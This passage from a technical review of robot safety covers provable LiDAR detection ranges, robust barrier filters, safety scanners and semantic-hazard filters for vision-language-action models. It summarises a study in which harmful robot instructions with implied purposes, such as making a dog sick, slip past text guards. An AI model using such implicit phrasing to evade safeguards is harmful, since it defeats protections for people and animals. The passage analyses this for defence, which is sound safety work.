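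In the proof, β is the slope between the last point on the ground and the first point on the obstacle. If a second beam hits the obstacle, the next slope is 90 degrees, so the slope changes first by β and then by 90 − β. At least one of those changes must be 45 degrees or more, so the algorithm always detects the obstacle. If only one beam hits, the algorithm detects the obstacle only if β exceeds 10 degrees.

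Suppose a sensor is two metres above the road, with beams 0.4 degrees apart, and an obstacle is 40 metres away. One beam reaches the ground at 36.7 metres. The next hits the obstacle 10 centimetres above the road, and the one after that is 38 centimetres above the road when it reaches the obstacle's distance. If the obstacle is taller than 38 centimetres, at least two beams hit it and the algorithm detects it. If it is 30 centimetres tall, only one beam hits it. The slope from the ground point to that hit is less than 2 degrees, so the algorithm classifies the obstacle as ground.

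The beams spread out with distance, so the guaranteed height grows with distance too. Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line on or above the exact curve, which gives a simple bound. The detector finds every obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor. They also extend the analysis to sloping obstacles, gaps beneath an obstacle, hills and small errors in the measured distances.

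### From detection to a speed limit

Suppose a safety regulation says that a car must avoid everything at least H metres tall. The bound then guarantees detection out to a distance of (H − b)/k, or to the LiDAR's maximum range if that is shorter. Subtracting a small safety margin leaves the distance D in which the car has to stop. A car at speed v first travels vL during the delay L before it brakes, then v²/(2a) while it slows down at rate a. Setting the sum equal to D and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

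v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

For the simulated car, Bansal and colleagues used a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres tall, about the height of a sedan's rear. This gave a maximum speed of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. That speed implies a D of about 21 metres, so the gaps between the beams limited the speed far more than the sensor's 100-metre range did.

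The assumed delay looks too short, since obstacle detection alone took up to 38 milliseconds in their measurements and the later steps took up to 10. Using 48 milliseconds in the formula lowers the limit slightly, to about 17.4 metres per second. The advantage of the formula is that anyone can see how much such a mistake changes the limit.

Bad weather has a much larger effect. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues say that haze cuts the LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With the other settings unchanged, the formula gives these limits:

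| Conditions | LiDAR range | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 m | 17.7 m/s |
| Haze | 10 m | 12.1 m/s |
| Dense fog | 1 m | 3.6 m/s |

The car would need to know how far its LiDAR can currently reach, a problem that Bansal and colleagues leave to other work.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public Waymo driving dataset, with 7,565 sightings of obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison confirmed 7,402 detections and flagged 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the data and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, leaving no real misses. This is encouraging, but many sightings show the same object in successive frames, so the test amounts to far fewer than 7,565 independent trials.

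In 2,400 simulated runs, a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. In a third of the runs, the researchers deleted the vehicle from the main system's detections. In those runs, below 17.71 metres per second, the car with the safety layer did as well as one that braked from the first instant, though it still crashed in some runs because it had started too close to stop. Above that speed, it crashed more often than the car that braked immediately.

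The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Every beam that hits something solid within range must return a strong enough signal, which rules out glass, very dark or mirror-like surfaces, and deliberate attacks. The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, which means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres. At least one measured point in front of it must lie on the ground, so very close obstacles need extra sensors. The obstacle must also be stationary or moving away. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that group points and remove noise.

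*Perception Simplex* also protects against fewer mistakes than an always-on shield would. Its safety layer corrects only missed detections, so it doesn't intervene if the main system detects an obstacle and still drives at it. FEARL's shield checks the action itself and would block it if the distances were right and a rule applied. The two methods would work well together, because a proved detection range would replace FEARL's assumption that the sensors are correct with conditions an engineer can check.

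### Widening the margin for a known error

Some sensor errors are small and have a known limit. A barrier filter, which restricts how quickly a robot can use up its safety margin b, can allow for these. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the measured state x̂ differs from the true one by at most ε. The command u must then satisfy

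ḃ(x̂, u) − ε(K₁ + K₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(b(x̂)).

Here ḃ is the rate at which b would change, and ‖u‖ is the size of the command. The constants K₁ and K₂ limit how much the other terms can vary between nearby states. The subtracted term covers the worst effect the error could have. When ε is zero, the inequality reduces to the ordinary barrier inequality.

Suppose a robot must stay 0.2 metres from a wall and can change its speed instantly. With α(b) = 0.5b, the inequality becomes

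v ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 0.2 − ε),

where v is the speed towards the wall and d̂ the measured distance. At a reading of 0.6 metres, a perfect sensor allows 0.2 metres per second. If the reading could be 10 centimetres off, the limit is 0.15. The robot stops when the reading falls to 0.3 metres, so the true distance is at least 0.2.

This method can't protect FEARL against lost readings. If glass 0.2 metres away reads as 3.0 metres, the error is 2.8 metres. With ε = 2.8, the speed limit is zero even at the longest possible reading, so the robot never moves.

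Larger errors can also leave the filter with no valid command. When a robot is between two obstacles, its sensors may be too inaccurate to show which is closer, so moving either way could increase the risk of a collision. The robot then needs to be safe without steering, which a balancing or fast-moving robot may not be. Dean and colleagues calculate, for each state, the largest error at which a valid command is still guaranteed to exist.

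They tested the filter on a simulated Segway. With a constant error in the measured tilt, an ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave its safe range, while the robust filter kept it inside. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the tilt and position. In that run the largest error was 0.201, just above the assumed limit of 0.2, so the theorem didn't strictly apply.

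The main practical difficulty is finding a limit on sensing error that always holds. For a laser, the manufacturer may state one. For a learned perception system, the limit has to hold in every state, but machine-learning research usually reports average errors. Dean and colleagues show how densely the training examples must cover the safe states for one simple type of model. Nobody has a comparable result for a foundation model used for perception in a setting such as a kitchen.

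The limit can also change as the robot moves. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) tested several filters on a tracked robot whose position error varied over time. A filter with a fixed margin made the robot brake early. Another adjusted its margin for how close the robot was to danger, but not for changes in the error, and became unsafe.

Rober and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the extra margin from the current state and error limit. In 1,000 simulated drone flights with large errors, an ordinary barrier filter failed in 17.7% and theirs in none. On the real GO2, they added a 15-centimetre sideways error to the natural drift. The ordinary filter kept the robot safe in seven of ten trials and the new one in all ten, but this difference could be due to chance. The learned margin has no formal guarantee. The researchers also set the error limit to cover both the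 added error and the growing drift, which is easier in a laboratory than in a building nobody has measured.

A short sensing range is easier to handle than a wrong reading. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) proves that a filter can ignore obstacles until they come within range and still keep its guarantee, as long as the sensors then measure them correctly.

### Scanners that check themselves

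Factories and warehouses have long used safety-rated laser scanners, built to the standard IEC 61496-3, to protect people from driverless trucks. ISO 3691-4, the standard for these trucks, requires the function that detects people to reach "performance level d". Under ISO 13849-1, that means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, on average. This figure covers equipment faults but not obstacles that a working scanner can't detect.

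These scanners constantly check themselves for faults. A typical model measures a reference target inside its housing on every rotation, and separate light beams check the window for dirt. The truck can move only while both of the scanner's output signals are on, and the scanner regularly tests that it can switch them off. A broken wire, a power cut or an internal fault stops the truck. Some models also treat a wide sector with no returns as a fault, while FEARL's software would mark the same sector as free space.

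Safety scanners also average or repeat measurements, but designers have to include the delay when they choose the stopping distance. For fixed machines, ISO 13855 assumes that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. A person moving at that speed would cover 0.72 metres during the combined delay from FEARL's quarter-second decisions and the 0.2-second lag of a five-scan average. That distance exceeds FEARL's 0.2-metre limit even before any allowance for braking or measurement error.

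ISO 3691-4 also specifies test objects, including an upright cylinder 7 centimetres wide that represents a person's leg. FEARL's third indoor rule could miss the cylinder, just as it could miss a chair leg.

A safety scanner could be wired directly to the motors of a robot like FEARL's, so that neither the large model nor the safety module could override a stop. The scanner would reduce the risk from broken electronics and dirty sensor windows, but it would still have trouble detecting glass. A common remedy in buildings is an opaque strip on the glass at the height of the laser.

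## Hazards that only the large model can recognise

A laser scanner can stop a robot before it reaches a person, but it can't tell whether the cup in the robot's gripper is full of boiling water. Dangers that depend on what things are, known as semantic hazards, also include a glass near a table edge and a knife held out to a child. Corsi and colleagues say that "many" safety requirements can be written in terms of simple sensors and give collisions and workspace limits as examples, but FEARL's rules don't cover semantic hazards.

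### Why distances can't settle the question

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of robot tasks that share a scene and call for closely matched movements, but one task in each pair is harmless and the other is dangerous. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove top. If a shield receives the same distances and joint positions in both tasks, it has to either block both or allow both.

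Writing the rule down is fairly easy. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, express household safety rules in temporal logic. One of them is

G(OvenOn → ¬Nearby(Oven, PaperTowel)),

which means that at all times, if the oven is on, no paper towel is near it. A computer can check this formula against a record of events, but something first has to decide whether the object beside the oven is a paper towel. A simulator already has that information, while a robot in a kitchen needs a camera and a model that can interpret the picture. Zhan and colleagues also point out that a robot's written plan can confirm that it will turn the oven off later, but can't confirm that the towel will stay far enough away.

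FEARL's safety rule has to hold for every context, which makes it hard to include such a judgement. Suppose one number in the context indicates whether a cup is hot, and engineers want the robot to keep hot cups a metre away from people. If the rule applies only when that number indicates "hot", a verifier could prove it for every context, but the robot could still carry boiling water past a child whenever the model misclassified the cup as cold. Applying the rule to every cup would prevent this, but the robot could then never hand anyone a drink.

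Engineers can therefore leave the hazard out, take the precaution with every object, or let the large model decide when to take it. Adding a sensor sometimes avoids the choice. An infrared thermometer can measure how hot an object is, for example, but there is no comparable sensor for value.

### AEGIS: the model names one obstacle

Even ordinary collision avoidance needs some semantic judgement when a robot arm handles objects, because the gripper has to touch one object and avoid the others. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, get this judgement from a vision-language model. Their filter, AEGIS, works in four steps:

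1. The model GLM-4.5V receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the single most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector searches the image for that name and keeps only its most confident match.
3. Depth measurements turn the match into a cloud of points in space. Software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster and fits an ellipsoid around it.
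4. A barrier filter adjusts the VLA's commands as little as possible while keeping a second ellipsoid, drawn around the gripper, from touching the first.

The proof covers only the fourth step. It guarantees that the gripper won't touch the obstacle if the model chose the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. If the model names the wrong object, the filter protects that object instead of the real obstacle. A second obstacle is also unprotected, because the model names only one. The third step can fail too, for instance by discarding a mug's handle as noise.

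An invented obstacle is less likely to cause a collision, but it can stop the robot from working. The detector may match the invented name to whichever object looks most similar. If the robot is supposed to pick up that object, the filter will keep the gripper away from it.

In 1,600 simulated SafeLIBERO episodes, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes for the VLA π0.5 from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked obstacles in front of the objects it needed. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, in which AEGIS chose the wrong obstacle, put it in the wrong place or made its ellipsoid too small. They also mention collisions with parts of the arm that the filter doesn't protect.

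### Reading the target from inside the VLA

Querying a large vision-language model about the scene at every step takes too long. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a common trade-off between fast geometric filters and slow semantic reasoning. *Your Model Already Knows* avoids the slow query by using a signal that the VLA already computes. Its filter, KNOWS, identifies the object the VLA is reaching for and treats every other object as an obstacle.

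The signal comes from an attention head, a small part of a transformer that controls how strongly each part of the input influences the next stage of the computation. The researchers measured all the heads in π0.5 over four episodes and selected one that concentrated on the object the robot was about to handle. At every step, KNOWS adds up this head's attention to each object over recent images and divides the total by the object's visible area, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. The object with the highest score becomes the target.

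If the two highest scores are too close, KNOWS treats every detected object as an obstacle. This keeps them all protected, but the robot may then be unable to grasp anything. A separate network detects and tracks the objects, and any that it misses are unprotected.

The researchers compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start but never updated it. Averaging their published results over the four groups of tasks gives these figures:

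| Obstacle | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, fixed obstacle | Collisions, KNOWS | Success without collision, fixed obstacle | Success without collision, KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | 87.6% | 17.8% | 23.6% | 63.1% | 59.9% |
| Still, in the arm's path | 77.0% | 23.9% | 31.3% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| Moving | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

KNOWS helped most when the obstacle moved. With still obstacles, the robot collided in about a fifth of the episodes even though the comparison filter had the obstacle's correct identity and position, so better recognition of that obstacle couldn't have prevented those collisions. Both filters protect only the gripper, so the elbow or upper arm can still hit something. VLPSA had far fewer collisions than AEGIS, largely because it protects more than the gripper, so perception may explain fewer of AEGIS's collisions than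 Hu and colleagues suggest.

A more basic weakness of KNOWS is that the attention head shows what the VLA is reaching for, which may not be what it should be reaching for. If the instruction names a bowl but the VLA reaches for a wine glass, the head will probably concentrate on the glass, so KNOWS will remove the glass from its list of obstacles just as the gripper approaches it. AEGIS is less exposed to this error because a different model chooses the obstacle.

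The attention signal might still help to detect mistakes. The researchers measured how strongly the head concentrated on the correct object early in 80 long episodes. When a successful episode was compared with a failed one, both chosen at random, the concentration was stronger in the successful episode 89% of the time. But this test used the simulator's record of which object was correct, and a robot in a kitchen would have to get that information from somewhere else.

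### When a safety layer may use a learned output

*Synergistic Simplex*, by Bansal and colleagues, examines when a safety check can use information from machine learning. It builds on *Perception Simplex*, which pairs a car's learned obstacle detector with a laser-based detector that has a proved detection range. The laser-based safety layer can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may brake for a car parked in the next lane. A neural network could provide the lane boundaries, but then the safety layer would depend on that network.

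Bansal and colleagues draw the car's software as a graph. An arrow from one function to another means that the second depends on the first, and a fault can travel along the arrow with some probability. Whether the safety layer may use an output depends on how that output relates to the learned obstacle detector:

- An *independent* output has no chain of arrows to or from the detector. The safety layer may use it.
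- An *upstream* output feeds into the detector. The safety layer may not use it.
- A *downstream* output depends on the detector. Using it could create a loop, which the analysis doesn't cover.

Excluding upstream outputs keeps a fault upstream from making both the learned detector and the laser-based layer miss the same object. Suppose a program sharpens the images before they reach the detector, and a fault in this program makes the detector miss a truck. The laser-based layer still finds the truck because it doesn't use the sharpened images.

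For independent outputs, let p be the probability that wrong lane boundaries lead to an unsafe plan, and q the probability that a missed obstacle does. Let r be the probability that wrong lane boundaries also disable the safety layer. The chance of an unsafe plan is then:

| What fails | Learned system alone | *Perception Simplex* | *Synergistic Simplex* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector | q | 0 | 0 |
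| Lane detector | p | p | p |
| Both | p + q − pq | p | p + qr − pqr |

The guarantee against a missed obstacle holds as long as the lane boundaries are right. If the system misses an obstacle and also gets the lane boundaries wrong, using the lanes increases the risk. With p = 0.1 and q = r = 0.5, the chance of an unsafe plan is 55% for the learned system alone, 10% for *Perception Simplex* and 32.5% for *Synergistic Simplex*. Bansal and colleagues accept the added risk because the earlier guarantee didn't cover double failures either.

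The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs per condition. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed in every run without a safety layer and in none with either safety layer. With an obstacle in the next lane, no car crashed, but *Perception Simplex* finished the route in one run out of ten. The version that used lane boundaries finished seven, mostly because it eased off the throttle instead of braking. These tests assumed that the lane boundaries were correct, so they don't measure the double failure in which the new design is riskier.

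Information can also flow from the safety layer to the learned system. When the safety layer rejects a plan, it can send the planner the obstacle's location and request a new plan. With this feedback, the car finished 29 of 39 runs in nuPlan, a second simulator. The feedback doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the safety layer also checks the new plan and brakes if it is unsafe. A foundation model could safely receive the same kind of feedback.

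### When one model produces every output

In the CARLA tests, a single neural network, TransFuser++, produced both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections. Neither output feeds into the other, so they count as independent under the definition. But both depend on features from the network's earlier layers. If the graph showed those shared features as a separate function, they would be upstream of the obstacle detector, and a fault in them could reach the safety layer through the lane boundaries. Excluding upstream outputs was supposed to prevent this kind of path.

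The formula for a double failure still holds, but double failures may be far more common than they would be if the two outputs failed independently. Low sun could cause errors in both outputs at once, just as a glass door can cause errors in both a camera and a rangefinder.

Bansal and colleagues answer that a car that has the wrong lane boundaries is in danger anyway, just like a car with broken brakes. This defence is reasonable for a function that a car can't drive without, but it is harder to apply to a household robot whose foundation model supplies the goal and the objects' names and positions, because engineers can't take any of those outputs for granted.

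The attention head in KNOWS fails the test even under the original definition, because the VLA uses it to compute the action that the filter checks. AEGIS passes because GLM-4.5V and π0.5 are separate networks, but they view the same scene and may make similar mistakes. In their position paper on modular guardrails, Kim and colleagues concede that foundation models from different developers can share training data and design choices, which makes one model a weaker check on another.

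It may be more useful to ask whether the model's output can remove restrictions or only add them. For example, an always-on shield might enforce distance rules from a rangefinder, while the large model can only add rules, such as keeping a hot cup away from a child. The distance rules still apply if the model misses a hazard, and the robot loses time if the model invents one. Lane boundaries and the attention head are riskier because they remove restrictions, so a mistake can take away existing protection.

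This approach has limits. Hallucinated hazards on both sides of the robot could leave it with no permitted action, so engineers would need to give the distance rules priority. A robot arm must also be allowed to touch an object, and the large model usually selects it.

### How well models recognise hazards

Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on harmless tasks only, then gave them the dangerous versions. As the VLAs became better at the harmless tasks, they also became better at the dangerous ones. After training, π0 completed 36% of harmless attempts and 33% of dangerous ones on average. It reached the point just before the harm in 61% of dangerous attempts, so its failures were often due to poor execution rather than restraint.

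The same thing happened on a physical arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby and 100 trials per instruction. π0 completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. For handing something to the baby, the rates were 89% and 82%.

Chen and colleagues then added a judge, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B, which could make the robot hold still before it did something dangerous. How well it recognised danger depended heavily on the kind of hazard:

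| Hazard | Dangerous cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal injury | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

A filter that perfectly enforced this judge's decisions would still have stopped none of the property hazards, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring. Across all seven categories, the judge missed an average of 23% of the dangerous cases. A filter that worked 99% of the time would let through about 23.8% of dangerous cases. Proving that the filter always works would reduce this only to 23%, so better recognition matters much more here than further verification.

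The judge also relied heavily on the wording of the instruction. It caught 92% of dangerous cases from the text alone but only 24% from the image alone. Adding the image to the text reduced false alarms from 25% to 14%, but also lowered the share of dangers caught to 83%. (These figures average the cases differently from the table.)

Wording becomes a serious weakness when someone doesn't state a harmful purpose plainly. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, attached harmful reasons to five ordinary kitchen tasks. In one, the robot had to put cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. The reason was implied, stated as a fact or announced bluntly, but the task stayed the same. π0.5 completed 95% to 97% of runs however the reason was expressed, as it did when the reason was harmless.

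Three text guards (models that screen instructions for harmful requests) flagged 92% to 98% of the blunt versions but only 0% to 6% of the implied ones. Human annotators recognised 82% of the implied ones as harmful. When Karne and Balaji adjusted the guards' thresholds for robot instructions, most guards had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions to stop more than half of the implied-harm runs. A better camera might not help, because the dog could be in another room.

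A second VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of the harmful requests, but it also failed whenever the instruction included a harmless reason, because it couldn't handle the extra sentence. As with π0's clumsiness, a low rate of harmful actions may reflect limited ability rather than greater safety.

Robot training may also make some knowledge about harm harder to use. Karne and Balaji trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless instructions using the models' internal activations. The probes were almost perfect on the language and vision-language models from which the two VLAs were built. After robot training, their scores for implied harm fell by 0.20 for π0.5 and by 0.27 for OpenVLA-OFT, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The models may still contain the information in a form these probes can't read, and a classifier based only on which words appeared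 did almost as well on the same instructions. Even so, a perception module may not keep everything its original vision-language model could recognise.

### The case for training the whole model

Instead of adding a filter, developers can train the VLA to avoid danger. SafeVLA, as *Physical AI* (2026) describes it, treats this as a constrained optimisation problem: maximise the expected task reward J_R while keeping the expected safety cost J_C at or below a budget d. A common way to solve such a problem is

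max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0 of J_R(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − d),

where θ stands for the model's weights and λ is a penalty that rises whenever the estimated cost exceeds the budget. According to *Physical AI*, SafeVLA lowered safety costs while maintaining task success, including under unfamiliar conditions.

Training has an advantage over a filter because it can change the robot's whole approach to a task. A filter corrects one action at a time and can push the robot into situations it never practised. For example, Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm unusually high to avoid an obstacle, and the VLA then behaved erratically. A trained model can also respond to context that nobody has turned into a geometric rule.

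Chen and colleagues provide strong evidence for this view. They added as many examples of the robot refusing dangerous instructions as there were ordinary demonstrations. On the physical arm, π0 then completed dangerous tasks in 0.4% of trials (two out of 500), down from 39.6%, and its success on harmless tasks did not fall. None of the filters for VLAs comes close to that result, though the filters address different hazards.

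But the refusals came from the same scenario generator as the tests, so the result is weak evidence about new kinds of hazard. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in tasks whose safe and dangerous versions looked alike, such as handing objects to a baby. SafeVLA's constraint also applies to an average, so a robot that has an accident in one run out of 100 would satisfy a limit of 0.01 accidents per run.

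The training signal may also miss hazards. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports 57% lower safety costs on average and a success rate 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. Its VLA learns partly from safety scores that a vision-language model assigns. If the scoring model missed property damage, as the judge in HazardArena did, the VLA could learn to miss it too. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains on future costs that a video model predicts, so its results depend on whether those predictions include the hazard.

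### The case for several layers

Kim and colleagues argue in a position paper that no single safeguard can cover physical danger, bad decisions and people's expectations. A collision filter can't detect when handing over a knife is dangerous, and a language model is too slow to prevent a collision. They propose a "decision gate" that screens plans and an "action gate" that enforces physical limits on every command.

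Their best example is a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. In the layered design, a monitor instead raises the action gate's minimum distance from the child to one metre, from the 0.3 metres used for ordinary obstacles. The robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away. The monitor's semantic judgement only adds protection in this example, so if it misses the heat, the robot still keeps the ordinary 0.3 metres, provided that something detects the child.

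The HazardArena results support using more than one layer. The judge caught no property hazards, while refusal training cut the rate at which the physical arm disposed of valuables from 41% to 0%. Refusal training still left failures in simulated baby handovers, while the judge caught 93% of personal hazards. Chen and colleagues evaluated the two methods separately and did not measure the benefit of combining them.

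Kim and colleagues go further and call modular guardrails "necessary", but they support this with arguments and examples, not experiments. Shared training data, which they acknowledge as a problem, also limits the benefit of adding more foundation models as judges. The action gate is more dependable because it can use different sensors and simple rules, but for semantic hazards it needs information about what to protect.

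### The case for proving only the critical parts

Zheng and colleagues, who also propose a Simplex-style backup, would focus formal proofs on parts with clear specifications, including the interfaces between perception and planning. FEARL applies the same idea to one small network.

For a semantic hazard, an engineer could write a contract between the perception system and the part that makes safety decisions. The contract might require the perception system to report every child within three metres in ordinary indoor light, or else report "unknown". A proof could then establish that the robot keeps its distance from every reported child and treats "unknown" as if a child were there. The contract states exactly which claim about perception the proof relies on, so engineers can test that claim separately.

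The proof can't ensure that the claim is true. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an error in translating a camera image into symbols can satisfy the interface's format and still invalidate all the reasoning that follows. Reporting "unknown" helps when the model detects its own uncertainty, but the system still treats a confident mistake as fact. Engineers can use paired tests like those in HazardArena to estimate how often this happens. The tests would give an error rate for the kinds of hazard they cover, and any overall safety claim would have to include that rate alongside the proof.
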